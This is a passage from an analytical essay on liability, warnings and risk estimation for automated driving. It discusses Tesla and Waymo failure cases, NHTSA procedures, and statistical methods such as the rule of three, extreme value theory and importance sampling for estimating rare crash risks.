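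The reply works only to the extent that the manufacturer actually pays. In the earlier example of an imaginary fork, better lane detection would have saved about 0.9 lives a year, worth $9 million. The company's own saving from that repair depends on the scheme:

| Who bears the cost of the deaths (illustrative) | Company's yearly saving from the repair |
|---|---|
| The company pays everything | $9 million |
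| Insurers pay and recover half from the company | $4.5 million |
| The company pays one-third because drivers were mostly at fault | $3 million |
| All users pay the same levy per mile | Nothing |

If the repair costs $5 million a year, it is worth making, but only a company that pays all the compensation would save money by making it. A flat levy on users is the worst arrangement for encouraging such repairs. A higher levy on models that crash more would help, because buyers would have a reason to avoid them. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin themselves want manufacturers to keep some liability as an incentive to improve.

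But if the company pays all the compensation, drivers may have less reason to watch the road. The effect is probably small when their own lives are at risk, because fear of death is a much stronger incentive than money, and a driver who looks at a phone at 65 mph is already ignoring it.

The handbook chapter on moral responsibility points out that preventing a repeat may need only a technical repair, with nobody punished. For example, while still investigating the Mountain View crash, the NTSB sent California's transport agency a recommendation about repairing safety equipment, without finding anyone liable. Tesla also added its lost-lane alert within three months of the crash, almost six years before it settled with the family. It may have acted to prevent further deaths, protect its reputation or avoid future lawsuits, but the timing does not show which.

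The cost of compensation is a weaker incentive for a company with few cars. At the imaginary fork, 1,000 cars a day led to a death every 200 days on average, so a company with 10 cars a day would expect one about every 55 years. Its managers could ignore the error for their whole careers and probably never pay compensation, even though each pass would be just as dangerous. A regulator that can order a repair before anyone dies would give them a much better reason to fix it.

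## Whether the faults were visible before anyone died

People must notice a fault before they can repair it or order its repair. A company that had good warning of a failure can hardly blame the resulting death on bad luck, and having a safe fleet does not excuse the company if the repair was cheap. If there was no warning, the death is closer to the kind Matthias described, where it is hard to find anyone to blame.

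### Where warnings come from

Most warnings are events that hurt nobody, such as a driver taking over from the system, an owner writing to the manufacturer, or a robotaxi getting a traffic ticket. Takeovers are probably the most common kind and the hardest to interpret. Fridman and colleagues found that Tesla drivers often switch Autopilot off when nothing tricky is happening, so a company that saw only the takeovers could not tell which ones corrected an error. Walter Huang's two corrections at Mountain View were in his car's log, but Tesla could learn from them only if someone there read it.

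A driver using driver assistance sees every error he corrects, but the company may see none of them. Robotaxi companies can review their own recordings, while people outside the company may never hear of an error unless a bystander films it.

NHTSA asks for all this evidence when it investigates. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, the agency demanded three years of complaints, field reports, crash reports, lawsuits and citations. It also asked how Waymo first learned of each incident and what relevant design changes the company had made since March 2020. The answers should show who knew about a fault and when.

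### What NHTSA can do before a death

Federal law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to tell NHTSA, notify the owners and repair the vehicles free of charge. If the manufacturer denies that there is a defect, the agency can investigate and order a recall, but manufacturers usually agree to a recall before it does. Companies call these recalls voluntary even though they follow a federal investigation.

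A vehicle can be legally defective even if the fault has never caused a death or a crash. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a federal appeals court held that a vehicle is defective if a significant number fail in normal use, including failures that result from misuse the maker could foresee. Two years later, in a case about GM carburettors that could leak fuel and start fires, the court said the law was meant to prevent injuries before they occurred. A recurring steering error can therefore be a defect even if drivers have always corrected it in time, as long as it poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

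The agency normally starts an investigation with a preliminary evaluation of how large the problem is. If the concern remains, it analyzes the problem's cause and severity in an engineering analysis, and may then ask for a recall. Anyone can petition for an investigation. If a recall does not seem to have worked, the agency can open a recall query. A company that does not answer the agency's questions faces fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million.

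No fixed number of reports triggers an NHTSA investigation. In November 2026 the agency opened one after five reports that the magnetic chest clips on a child's car seat had broken into small pieces, including one that a child had put in their mouth. The same day, it opened an engineering analysis of Honda engines that failed to restart after stopping. It had received 701 complaints about them.

### Warnings that lead to nothing

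People who know how something turned out tend to think it was easier to predict than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave people evidence about the risk of a flood. About a quarter of those deciding beforehand thought a city should pay for a precaution, but more than half of those who learned that the flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to pay for it. A jury in a case about a fatal crash also knows the outcome. It sees the complaint that matched the crash, but few or none of the similar complaints that were not followed by a crash.

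Suppose, with invented numbers, that a carmaker receives 10,000 reports of odd steering a year, and that one of them describes a fault that will kill somebody. Suppose also that engineers can replay each drive in simulation for $200 and would recognise the dangerous fault when they saw it. Checking every report would cost $2 million, and preventing the death is worth $10 million by the figure used earlier. By Learned Hand's formula, the company would be negligent if it didn't check them all, even though nobody could have told from the reports which one described the fatal fault. The cost of checking a warning may therefore matter more than how alarming it looks.

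Engineers can act on a report most easily when it gives the place and the software version, because they can then try to reproduce the error. A report also matters more if the error has recurred, which makes a freak event less likely, or if the error could plausibly cause more harm. With some faults, the company can protect people before it understands the cause, for example by switching a feature off on one stretch of road.

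### The Seattle lane divider

Tesla had at least one crash to learn from before Huang died. In September 2017, a Model S on Autopilot struck a lane divider in Hayward, California, in circumstances similar to those of Huang's crash, according to IIHS's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation*.

Further warnings came within days of his death. *Watch Tesla Autopilot Head Toward Location of Fatal Model X Accident* (Stumpf, 2018) quotes a Seattle-area owner, known on Reddit as Beastpilot. By his account, he had used Autopilot for six months without trouble when his car installed an update one Friday night. It drove normally all weekend and on Monday morning, but 18 minutes into his drive home that day it drove "straight at a barrier at 60 mph", he wrote. The barrier separated the freeway from a carpool lane that split off to the left, much like the fork at Mountain View. In a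 video from the same online discussion, Autopilot appeared to ignore the split and centre the car between the two outermost lines, which would aim it at the divider.

According to Mayersen's *Tesla Autopilot is steering towards lane dividers again*, the driver told Tesla at once and got no reply. The swerving stopped with an update several weeks later, but returned in October 2018. He reported it again, got no reply, and an update a few weeks later stopped it. By March 2019 he had a Model 3, which had no trouble until it installed version 2019.5.15. Robitzki's *Video Shows Tesla Autopilot Steering Toward Highway Barriers* describes footage the driver posted that month. The car passes the divider correctly several times, then steers towards it so sharply that he has to intervene.

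Most of this is one owner's account. Tesla issued updates often, so the fixes may have had nothing to do with his reports, though someone at the company may have read them without replying. The last episode also involved a different model of car. But the video is good evidence that a year after Huang's death, a Tesla could still steer toward a divider, even after a few successful passes.

The account also weakens one argument for blaming the supervising driver, that he can learn where his car makes mistakes. That knowledge lasts only until the next update. Beastpilot pointed out that in a household with several drivers, one may install an update without the others knowing.

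Software engineers call a fault that returns in a later version a regression. They usually guard against regressions by turning every known error into a test and running all the tests on each new version before release. Mayersen thinks this was harder for Tesla than for companies whose cars use detailed 3D maps, because Tesla had to recreate what its cameras and radar would detect. Tesla would not disclose how regularly it ran such tests. The difficulty only partly excuses Tesla, because it could also have had a test driver take each new version past a few notorious forks.

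Soon after the Mountain View crash, another owner drove a Model S to the same stretch of Highway 101 and switched on Autopilot. Within seconds the car veered towards the barrier, and it reportedly did the same on two more drives over the next two days. When Stumpf asked Tesla about the video, a spokesperson said that drivers must stay attentive and repeated the company's comparison of fatal accident rates, but did not explain why the car steered towards the barrier.

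By April 2018, Tesla had access to reports that described a repeatable error and named the places where it happened, and there had already been a death at one of those places. If Tesla received the reports and did not check them, it could not reasonably have called another death of this kind bad luck. But nearly all of the reports came after Huang died, so they are much weaker evidence of what Tesla should have known before his death.

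### Full Self-Driving in sun glare

In 2023, a Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving hit and killed Johna Story, 71, at high speed on an Arizona highway. Blinding sun had already caused other cars to crash there, and she had got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic around them. Hers was the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026).

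Low sun is one of the most foreseeable road hazards, and Tesla's engineers did not need a complaint to know that it can blind a camera. It is less clear whether they had evidence, before Story died, that the software would not detect that the camera was blinded. Without that detection, a car may carry on at full speed instead of slowing down or alerting the driver.

Relying on a human supervisor is also risky in glare, because glare can blind the driver too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in strong glare the car fails to detect a person ahead 1 time in 1,000, and that an attentive driver normally misses that person 1 time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, both happen together 1 time in a million. But if the same glare makes the driver miss 1 person in 10, they happen together 1 time in 10,000, a hundred times as often. At Mountain View, by contrast, Huang's game and the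 faded line had separate causes.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, when it knew of four crashes in glare, fog or dust, including Story's. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis. The agency found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system had not detected common conditions that impaired its cameras until immediately before impact. From Tesla's answers, the agency learned of more crashes in which the system either did not detect that its vision was degraded or alerted the driver too late. In each of these, the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

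After Story's death, Tesla and the agency both had a growing set of similar crashes, which is stronger evidence than one owner's complaint. But the number of crashes does not give the rate, which also depends on how often Teslas drive through glare without trouble. The agency took about 17 months to reach the second stage, and drivers kept using the system in the meantime. As a stopgap, Tesla could conceivably have restricted the system when the sun was low and nearly straight ahead, which a car can calculate from its position, its direction and the time. That would have annoyed many commuters and would not have covered dust or fog.

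Story's daughter sued both Tesla and the driver. *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Fatal Pedestrian Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (Chen, 2026) reported on 27 June 2026 that the case had settled. The terms are secret, so the case will not establish what Tesla knew in 2023. Tesla executives said in April 2026 that the company had changed the cameras on older vehicles to address the problem. As of 1 July, the engineering analysis had not led to a recall, and no public evidence showed whether the change was enough.

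### Waymo and the stopped school buses

All American states forbid drivers to pass a school bus while its stop arm is out and children are getting on or off. Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly broke this law in Atlanta and Austin. They hit nobody, but the danger was well known. Other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023, according to NHTSA figures in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

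| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Start of the period in which Atlanta's schools counted illegal passes |
| August 2025 | Start of the period in which Austin's schools counted them |
| Mid-September | Waymo widely installs the software version it later recalls |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo traces to that version |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a repair in every affected car |
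| 20 November | Austin's schools demand that Waymo stop driving at school-bus times |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 11 December to 14 January 2026 | At least five more incidents in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query |

The fault came from two design choices that were each reasonable on their own. Waymo had designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. In August 2025 it changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car with the new version would stop or slow for a school bus, determine that it might be in the bus's way, and drive on to clear the road while the stop arm was still out. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 vehicles had the defect.

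In October, Waymo's engineers were already analysing a rise in the number of cars passing school buses, and they identified the cause that month. On 30 October the company decided to send out a repair ahead of its next regular release, and the first cars had it six days later.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) starts from a single media report from Atlanta, about a robotaxi that stopped at a side street and then drove around the front of a bus near children who were getting off. The agency reasoned that the likelihood of earlier incidents was "high" because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. This is a good way to treat a warning when a whole fleet shares the same driving policy.

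The news from Atlanta prompted Austin's school district to check its own recordings. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch human drivers who broke the law, and without them it might never have had these warnings about Waymo's cars. By mid-January 2026 it had counted 24 violations by the cars. Atlanta's schools had counted six by early December, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025).

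Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations to all drivers, so Waymo's share was about a third of one per cent. An assistant chief of the district's police replied that about 98% of people who got one violation in the first semester did not get a second. The comparison is a little unfair, since Waymo's fleet meets far more buses than any one driver does. But the problem was unusual because a ticket usually teaches a human driver to stop, while the fleet kept making the mistake until engineers changed the software, and made it again after the change.

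### Whether the school-bus repair worked

On 20 November the district's lawyer wrote that Waymo had committed five violations since 5 November, when it said the updates were in place, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of those cars may not have had the updates yet, because Waymo did not finish installing them until 17 November. But violations continued after every car had them. On 19 December a robotaxi slowed but did not fully stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it towards a bus, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*.

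The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. The request would have suspended service for about eight hours a day, including both rush hours, and some of the robotaxis would have been replaced by human drivers, who also pass buses illegally. Still, Waymo could have considered a narrower restriction, such as keeping its cars away from bus routes at those times. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two of its cars, but two or three more violations followed.

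Waymo repaired its cars before it agreed to a recall. On 24 November Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed to ask whether the company planned to file one (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo's safety board decided to do so eight days later, after considering how often human drivers pass buses illegally. The company announced the recall that Friday and said its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

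The recall put the cause, the dates and the promised repair on the public record, even though every car already had the new software. Outsiders could then compare the promised repair with how the cars behaved afterwards. The Seattle owner had no such record for the updates that seemed to fix his Tesla.

The repair may have failed partly because the cars had more than one fault. Waymo traced the behaviour in its recall to software from August 2025, so any illegal passes in Atlanta before then must have had another cause. It linked 12 citations to that behaviour, but the two cities had counted about 25 illegal passes by late November.

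One incident had a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved.

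The software had stopped correctly, so a better rule about buses would not have prevented this. The assistant gave the wrong answer to a simple question, but Waymo had chosen to let one person's answer release the car. It could have required a second check whenever the software suspected a school bus. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this account in March.

NHTSA's recall query, opened in November 2026, covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency found that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the repair, and it wants to know why. That is a bad sign, but the repair may still have helped. The period after it was longer than the period before, so more incidents could have happened in it even if the weekly rate had fallen. In Austin the rate seems to have fallen a little. The school district's letter gave a rate of 1.5 violations a week,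 according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. Five more violations happened between the letter and mid-January, or roughly one for each week of term. With so few incidents, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Waymo told Reuters it had received no citations since March 2026, The Straits Times reported. If so, later changes may have worked where the first repair did not. But schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped buses in which a Waymo drove on too soon. In December 2025, NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped bus. Twenty-four violations might compare well with human drivers if there were 50,000 encounters, but would be alarming if there were only 500.

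## How the risk of rare fatal failures is estimated

A robotaxi fleet meets enough stopped school buses for its operator to measure how often its cars pass them illegally. Death rates are much harder to measure because deaths are rare. In the United States, one person dies for roughly every 80 to 90 million miles driven by people, about as far as a hundred drivers travel in their lifetimes. A small fleet of automated cars could be several times as deadly per mile as human drivers and still go years without killing anyone.

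Whether the risk of a rare fatal failure can be estimated affects blame, because a company is at fault for a risk only if it knew, or could have found out, roughly how large the risk was. Engineers call the danger from very rare but very severe events tail risk. They can estimate it by counting deaths after they happen, or by using data on more common events to predict how many deaths to expect.

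### What a record without deaths can show

Suppose that a fleet has a chance r of killing someone in any given mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. By convention, statisticians treat a rate as too high to be plausible if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The limit is where

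e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if nobody has died in n miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 3/n per mile. A fleet with no deaths in 3 million miles could still be killing an average of one person per million miles, more than 80 times the human rate. The fleet may be far safer than that, but 3 million miles without a death is not enough evidence to establish it.

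Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, turned the calculation round. They asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the answer at 95% confidence is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. That distance depends on the desired level of confidence. It is about 64 million miles at 50% confidence, a level carmakers sometimes use for components, and about 422 million miles at 99%.

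The test is also very hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet twice as safe has a 22% chance, and even one ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. A fleet that has had one death would need a total of about 435 million miles to reach the same confidence.

Measuring a death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below some limit. The margin of error on a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x of the count, so an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count, and a safer fleet would have to drive even further.

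Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo has since driven almost 275 million miles with nobody at the wheel, but mostly in a commercial service, which exposed the public to the risk while the evidence accumulated.

### Tesla's and Waymo's records

Tesla has joined Waymo in publishing its mileage, and reported that its driverless robotaxis drove 3.11 million miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026 without injuring anyone (Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026)). By the rule of three, their death rate is below about 96 per 100 million miles, or 80 times the human rate. This limit offers almost no reassurance, because a fleet 20 times as deadly as human drivers would have had nearly an even chance of driving that far without a death.

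The record is more informative about injuries because they are more common than deaths. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 collisions with injuries over the same distance. If its robotaxis were no safer than human drivers, they would have had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of causing none. But Tesla counts only injuries from collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact, so it left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and one person went to hospital. The comparison is fair only if the human figure excludes the same kinds of collision.

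AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) notes that Tesla's total excludes miles driven with a safety monitor on board. AutoGuide also found that in the 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's database of automated driving, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph, and none happened on a highway. The record is therefore of little use for estimating the risk on faster roads, where crashes are more likely to kill. Tesla later announced more than 10 million autonomous miles but did not specify how many were driverless, according to UA.News' *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous miles*. Even if all those miles were driverless and nobody had died, the upper bound on the death rate would still be 30 per 100 million miles.

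Waymo's 271.3 million miles are so close to RAND's figure that small choices decide whether its cars pass the test. By the end of June 2026, two people had died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, and Waymo does not appear to have caused either death. (The crash in Dallas came later.) The table compares this record with four human benchmarks:

| Human benchmark, in deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths expected in 271.3 million miles | Waymo's deaths on that basis | Chance that drivers at the benchmark rate would do as well |
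|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 (national rate, 2013) | 3.0 | 0 | 5.2% |
| 1.2 (approximate national rate, 2024) | 3.3 | 0 | 3.9% |
| 0.6 (illustrative, for safer roads or drivers) | 1.6 | 0 | 20% |
| 1.8 (illustrative, counting every vehicle in a fatal crash) | 4.9 | 2 | 13% |

At the usual 5% threshold, Waymo narrowly fails the test against the 2013 rate and narrowly passes against the 2024 rate. Neither is an ideal benchmark, because the national rate includes rural roads, freeways and motorcycles, whose riders die about 20 times as often per mile. Waymo advises against using national averages because crash risk varies widely by location. Its human benchmark for crashes that cause serious injury or death is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

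Deaths that the car did not cause must be treated the same way in the Waymo rate and the national rate. The national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles crashed, so it is closer to the rate at which drivers cause deaths than to the rate at which they are involved in them. It is therefore a reasonable benchmark for deaths that a Waymo caused. Counting every death in a crash involving a Waymo requires a higher benchmark, because the average fatal crash involves roughly one and a half vehicles. The result of that comparison is inconclusive. The zeros in the table rely on accounts that come partly from Waymo. If its car had been to blame for one of the two deaths, the upper bound on the rate at which it causes deaths would rise from 1.1 to about 1.7 per 100 million miles.

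Software changes weaken the evidence further, because the 271.3 million miles were driven by many versions. If the current version has driven 30 million miles without causing a death, its own record supports only an upper limit of about 10 such deaths per 100 million miles. The earlier miles are still relevant, since most updates leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged. But an update can make a car worse, as happened when one led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses.

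A compromise is to start with a judgement about how dangerous the new version is and revise it as the cars drive more miles. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that a version causes 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles and a 10% chance that it causes 12, ten times the human rate. After 30 million miles without a death, Bayes' theorem reduces the probability of the bad case to about 0.3%. If the bad case were only twice the human rate, the same miles would reduce its probability only to about 5%. It therefore takes far more driving to rule out a version that is moderately worse than a human than one that is disastrously worse.

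### Estimating deaths from milder crashes

The simplest way to estimate deaths sooner is to count less serious crashes and assume a fixed ratio of deaths to those crashes. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. For self-driving cars, an analyst takes the ratio of deaths to milder crashes among human drivers and multiplies it by the fleet's count of milder crashes. The method assumes that the fleet's crashes are as likely to be fatal as those of human drivers.

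Waymo's data allow a test of this assumption, using serious injuries instead of deaths. On its benchmarks, human drivers would have had 1,024 injury crashes and 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, a ratio of about 18 to 1. Waymo had 183 injury crashes, so at the same ratio about 10 would have involved a serious injury or death. Only 3 did, and chance alone would produce 3 or fewer less than 1% of the time. Waymo's crashes seem to be milder than human ones, probably in part because in so many of them another vehicle hits a Waymo from behind.

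The estimate also depends on which type of milder crash is used. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, but 95% fewer crashes that deploy one of its own airbags. Its cars would cause about 0.6 deaths in 271.3 million miles if deaths fall in proportion to injury crashes, but about 0.15 if they fall in proportion to those airbag crashes. Both estimates suggest that Waymo causes fewer deaths than human drivers do, which is hard to show from its record of deaths alone, but the first is four times the second. Very minor collisions are probably a poor basis for estimating deaths. In 41% of the collisions between vehicles or with objects that Waymo has to report, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

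The ratio could also mislead in the opposite direction, by badly underestimating deaths from an error that causes hardly any minor crashes. Walter Huang's Tesla made this kind of error at Mountain View, where it steered into the gore, the area between diverging lanes. He usually corrected it in time to prevent a crash, but when he did not, the car hit a barrier at 70.8 mph.

### Extreme value theory and near misses

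Near misses are much more common than crashes, so analysts can estimate the risk of a crash from them using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for extrapolating to events rarer than those observed. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a few decades of river levels. For cars, the analyst needs a measure of how close two road users came to colliding. One such measure is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it, where zero means a collision.

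The analyst chooses a threshold, such as 1 second, keeps only the encounters with a shorter gap, and records how far each one falls below it. For a high enough threshold, the theory predicts that these shortfalls will roughly follow a particular curve, the generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that a shortfall is greater than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale, σ, describes the typical size of a shortfall, and the shape, ξ, describes how quickly shortfalls become rarer as they get larger. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). The analyst fits both numbers to the near misses, then uses them to calculate the chance of a shortfall of a full second, which is a crash.

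Small errors in the shape parameter ξ greatly change the estimated risk of a crash. Suppose that the scale parameter σ is 0.1 seconds. If ξ is 0, about 1 near miss in 22,000 is a crash. If ξ is 0.1, the figure is about 1 in 1,000, and if ξ is −0.1, a crash is impossible. With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data could not distinguish between these three cases. Ten thousand near misses would be enough, provided that the curve describes the crashes as well as the near misses.

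In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006), Songchitruksa and Tarko used this method to estimate the number of right-angle collisions at 12 intersections with traffic lights. At seven of them, the estimate was consistent with the number of crashes on record. This is encouraging for a method that needs no crash data, but the short observation periods made the estimates very uncertain, and the drivers were human.

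The main worry about estimating an automated car's crash risk from its near misses is that the two may differ in more than severity. A driver who brakes a little late has a near miss, and one who brakes even later crashes, so both events belong on the same curve. But a car that fails to detect a barrier drives on as though the road were clear, rather than braking late. With driver assistance, the severity of a near miss also depends on how quickly the human reacts. A driver absorbed in a game differs from one watching the road by more than a slightly slower reaction, so Huang's corrections on other mornings would have been a poor basis for estimating his risk. An estimate of crashes also has to be converted into deaths, which raises the problem of ratios again.

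### Simulating dangerous situations more often

A simulator can create the dangerous encounters that a real car would wait years to meet. But an accurate simulation of ordinary traffic is almost as uneventful as ordinary traffic, so even a computer would waste nearly all its time on safe driving. Importance sampling deals with this by making dangerous events more common and then correcting for the exaggeration. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, describe a version with four steps:

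1. Build simulated traffic in which drivers behave, and make mistakes, about as often as real people do. In their simulator, each driver sometimes overlooks one of the six nearest vehicles.
2. At each moment, look for the vehicle that poses the greatest threat to the car under test. The threat is the chance that the vehicle makes a given manoeuvre, multiplied by the chance that the manoeuvre leads to a crash.
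3. Make that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres much more common than they are in real traffic, and leave the other vehicles alone.
4. Weight each simulated drive by p/q, where p is its probability in ordinary traffic and q is its probability in the altered traffic.

The average of the weighted results is the estimated crash rate. Suppose drivers run a certain red light in 1 of every 100,000 encounters, and the simulator raises this to 1 in 10. Each simulated encounter with a red-light runner then has a weight of 1/10,000. If the car crashes in 50 of 10,000 simulated encounters, and all 50 crashes involve red-light runners, the estimated rate is 50 × 1/10,000 ÷ 10,000, or 1 crash in 2 million encounters. Without the exaggeration, 10,000 encounters would most likely have included no red-light runners.

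In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (October 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, a free automated driving system that many researchers use, on about 3,500 laps of a simulated town with roundabouts and traffic lights. They estimated that it would crash about 3 times per 1,000 miles, compared with 3 times per million miles for human drivers. It also failed 8 of 14 separate tests of basic skills. In the test where a pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk, 79% of cases ended in a collision.

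The comparison with human drivers is imprecise. *TeraSim* (2025), an earlier paper on the same simulator, put Autoware's crash rate at about 2,000 times the human rate instead of 1,000. Most of the difference comes from the human benchmark, which rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles. The newer results also seem to come from a set of laps already described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). By either estimate, Autoware was far more dangerous than a human driver in this simulator. These results are not evidence about Waymo or Tesla, which use different software.

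Because the simulation bypassed Autoware's perception and gave it the exact position of every object, the test could not have revealed an error like the one at Mountain View, where the car probably mistook one line for another. The simulated traffic had a realistic crash rate of 2.93 per million miles, but the researchers had adjusted the simulated drivers' mistakes to match crash records, so that rate is weak evidence that the drivers are realistic in other ways.

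The simulator uses a model of human driving to predict which manoeuvres will lead to a crash, so it concentrates on situations that would be dangerous for a human driver. Weighting corrects for this on average, but situations that are dangerous only for the software will seldom come up in the simulation. The estimate will look reassuringly low until one does, and then a single crash can have enough weight to change the whole estimate.

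Still, the simulation found faults that nobody had been looking for. In one case, another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, and Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions, so a fixed list of tests would probably have missed it. The researchers reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving on a real track, using a dummy vehicle and a dummy child. It passed all ten tests. Even if these had been a random sample of dangerous encounters, the result would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. Passing a short track test is therefore weak evidence that a car is safe, though such tests are a good way to find unsafe cars.

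### Combining the failure rates of components

Another approach is to estimate how often each part of the system fails and calculate how often those failures lead to a crash. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) built a model of this kind in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*. The simulated car is always in one of eight states, depending on whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is going faster or slower than about 34 mph, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. The researchers used recordings of human driving to estimate how often a car moves from one state to another.

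A hazard can cause an accident in two main ways. The car's perception system may miss it or detect it too late, or the driving policy may respond badly to a hazard that was detected. The model counts any accident above 34 mph as serious. A computer uses the failure rates to calculate the chance of a serious accident over 9,100 hours, a little more than a year of continuous driving.

With perfect perception and a driving-policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵ (apparently per hour of dealing with hazards), the chance is 1.2%. With a perfect driving policy and perception that overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000, it is about 0.1%. Popov and colleagues conclude that safety is very sensitive to the reliability of the driving policy. But the comparison does not show that real companies should worry less about perception, because the driving-policy figure is a rate over time and the perception figure is a chance per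 hazard. Popov and colleagues also say that even 1 overlooked hazard in 1,000 is probably very optimistic.

A 1.2% chance in 9,100 hours amounts to about one serious accident every 28 million miles, at the assumed average speed of about 37 mph. The researchers think their results compare poorly with human driving, but this is hard to judge because people have injury crashes more often than this rate and fatal crashes less often, and the model does not estimate how many of the serious accidents would be fatal.

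Nobody has measured some of the most important inputs, such as how often a driving policy fails after the car has detected a hazard, so the researchers tried a range of values. This shows which failures matter most and how reliable each part would have to be, but the estimated accident rate is only as accurate as the assumed failure rates. Even the human driving data had gaps, since 7 of the 56 possible changes of state never occurred in the recordings. Popov and colleagues accept that once a fleet has driven far enough to measure its accident rate directly, the model would give a less certain estimate from the same data. They see the model as a tool for early design.

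A model like this will also underestimate the danger if it treats failures with a shared cause as independent. For example, low sun can blind both a car's camera and its driver.

### Situations nobody has modelled

All these methods rely on what people have already counted or described. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) points out that in practice engineers cannot identify every hazardous state in advance and have to add new ones as they find them. A simulator can reveal unexpected combinations of things its designers included, such as two cars at an awkward angle in a roundabout, but not a failure that involves something they left out. Uber's software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and Cruise's could not recognise a person under the car. If the engineers who built a simulator had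 overlooked the same possibilities, millions of simulated miles would not have revealed either problem.

One unusual situation may be too rare to matter, but there may be a great many of them. Koopman calls this a heavy tail, in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). His worry is that a company can repair every failure it finds and hardly become any safer, because the next failure will be something else. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen:

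| | Few common faults | Many rare faults |
|---|---|---|
| Number of faults | 10 | 10,000 |
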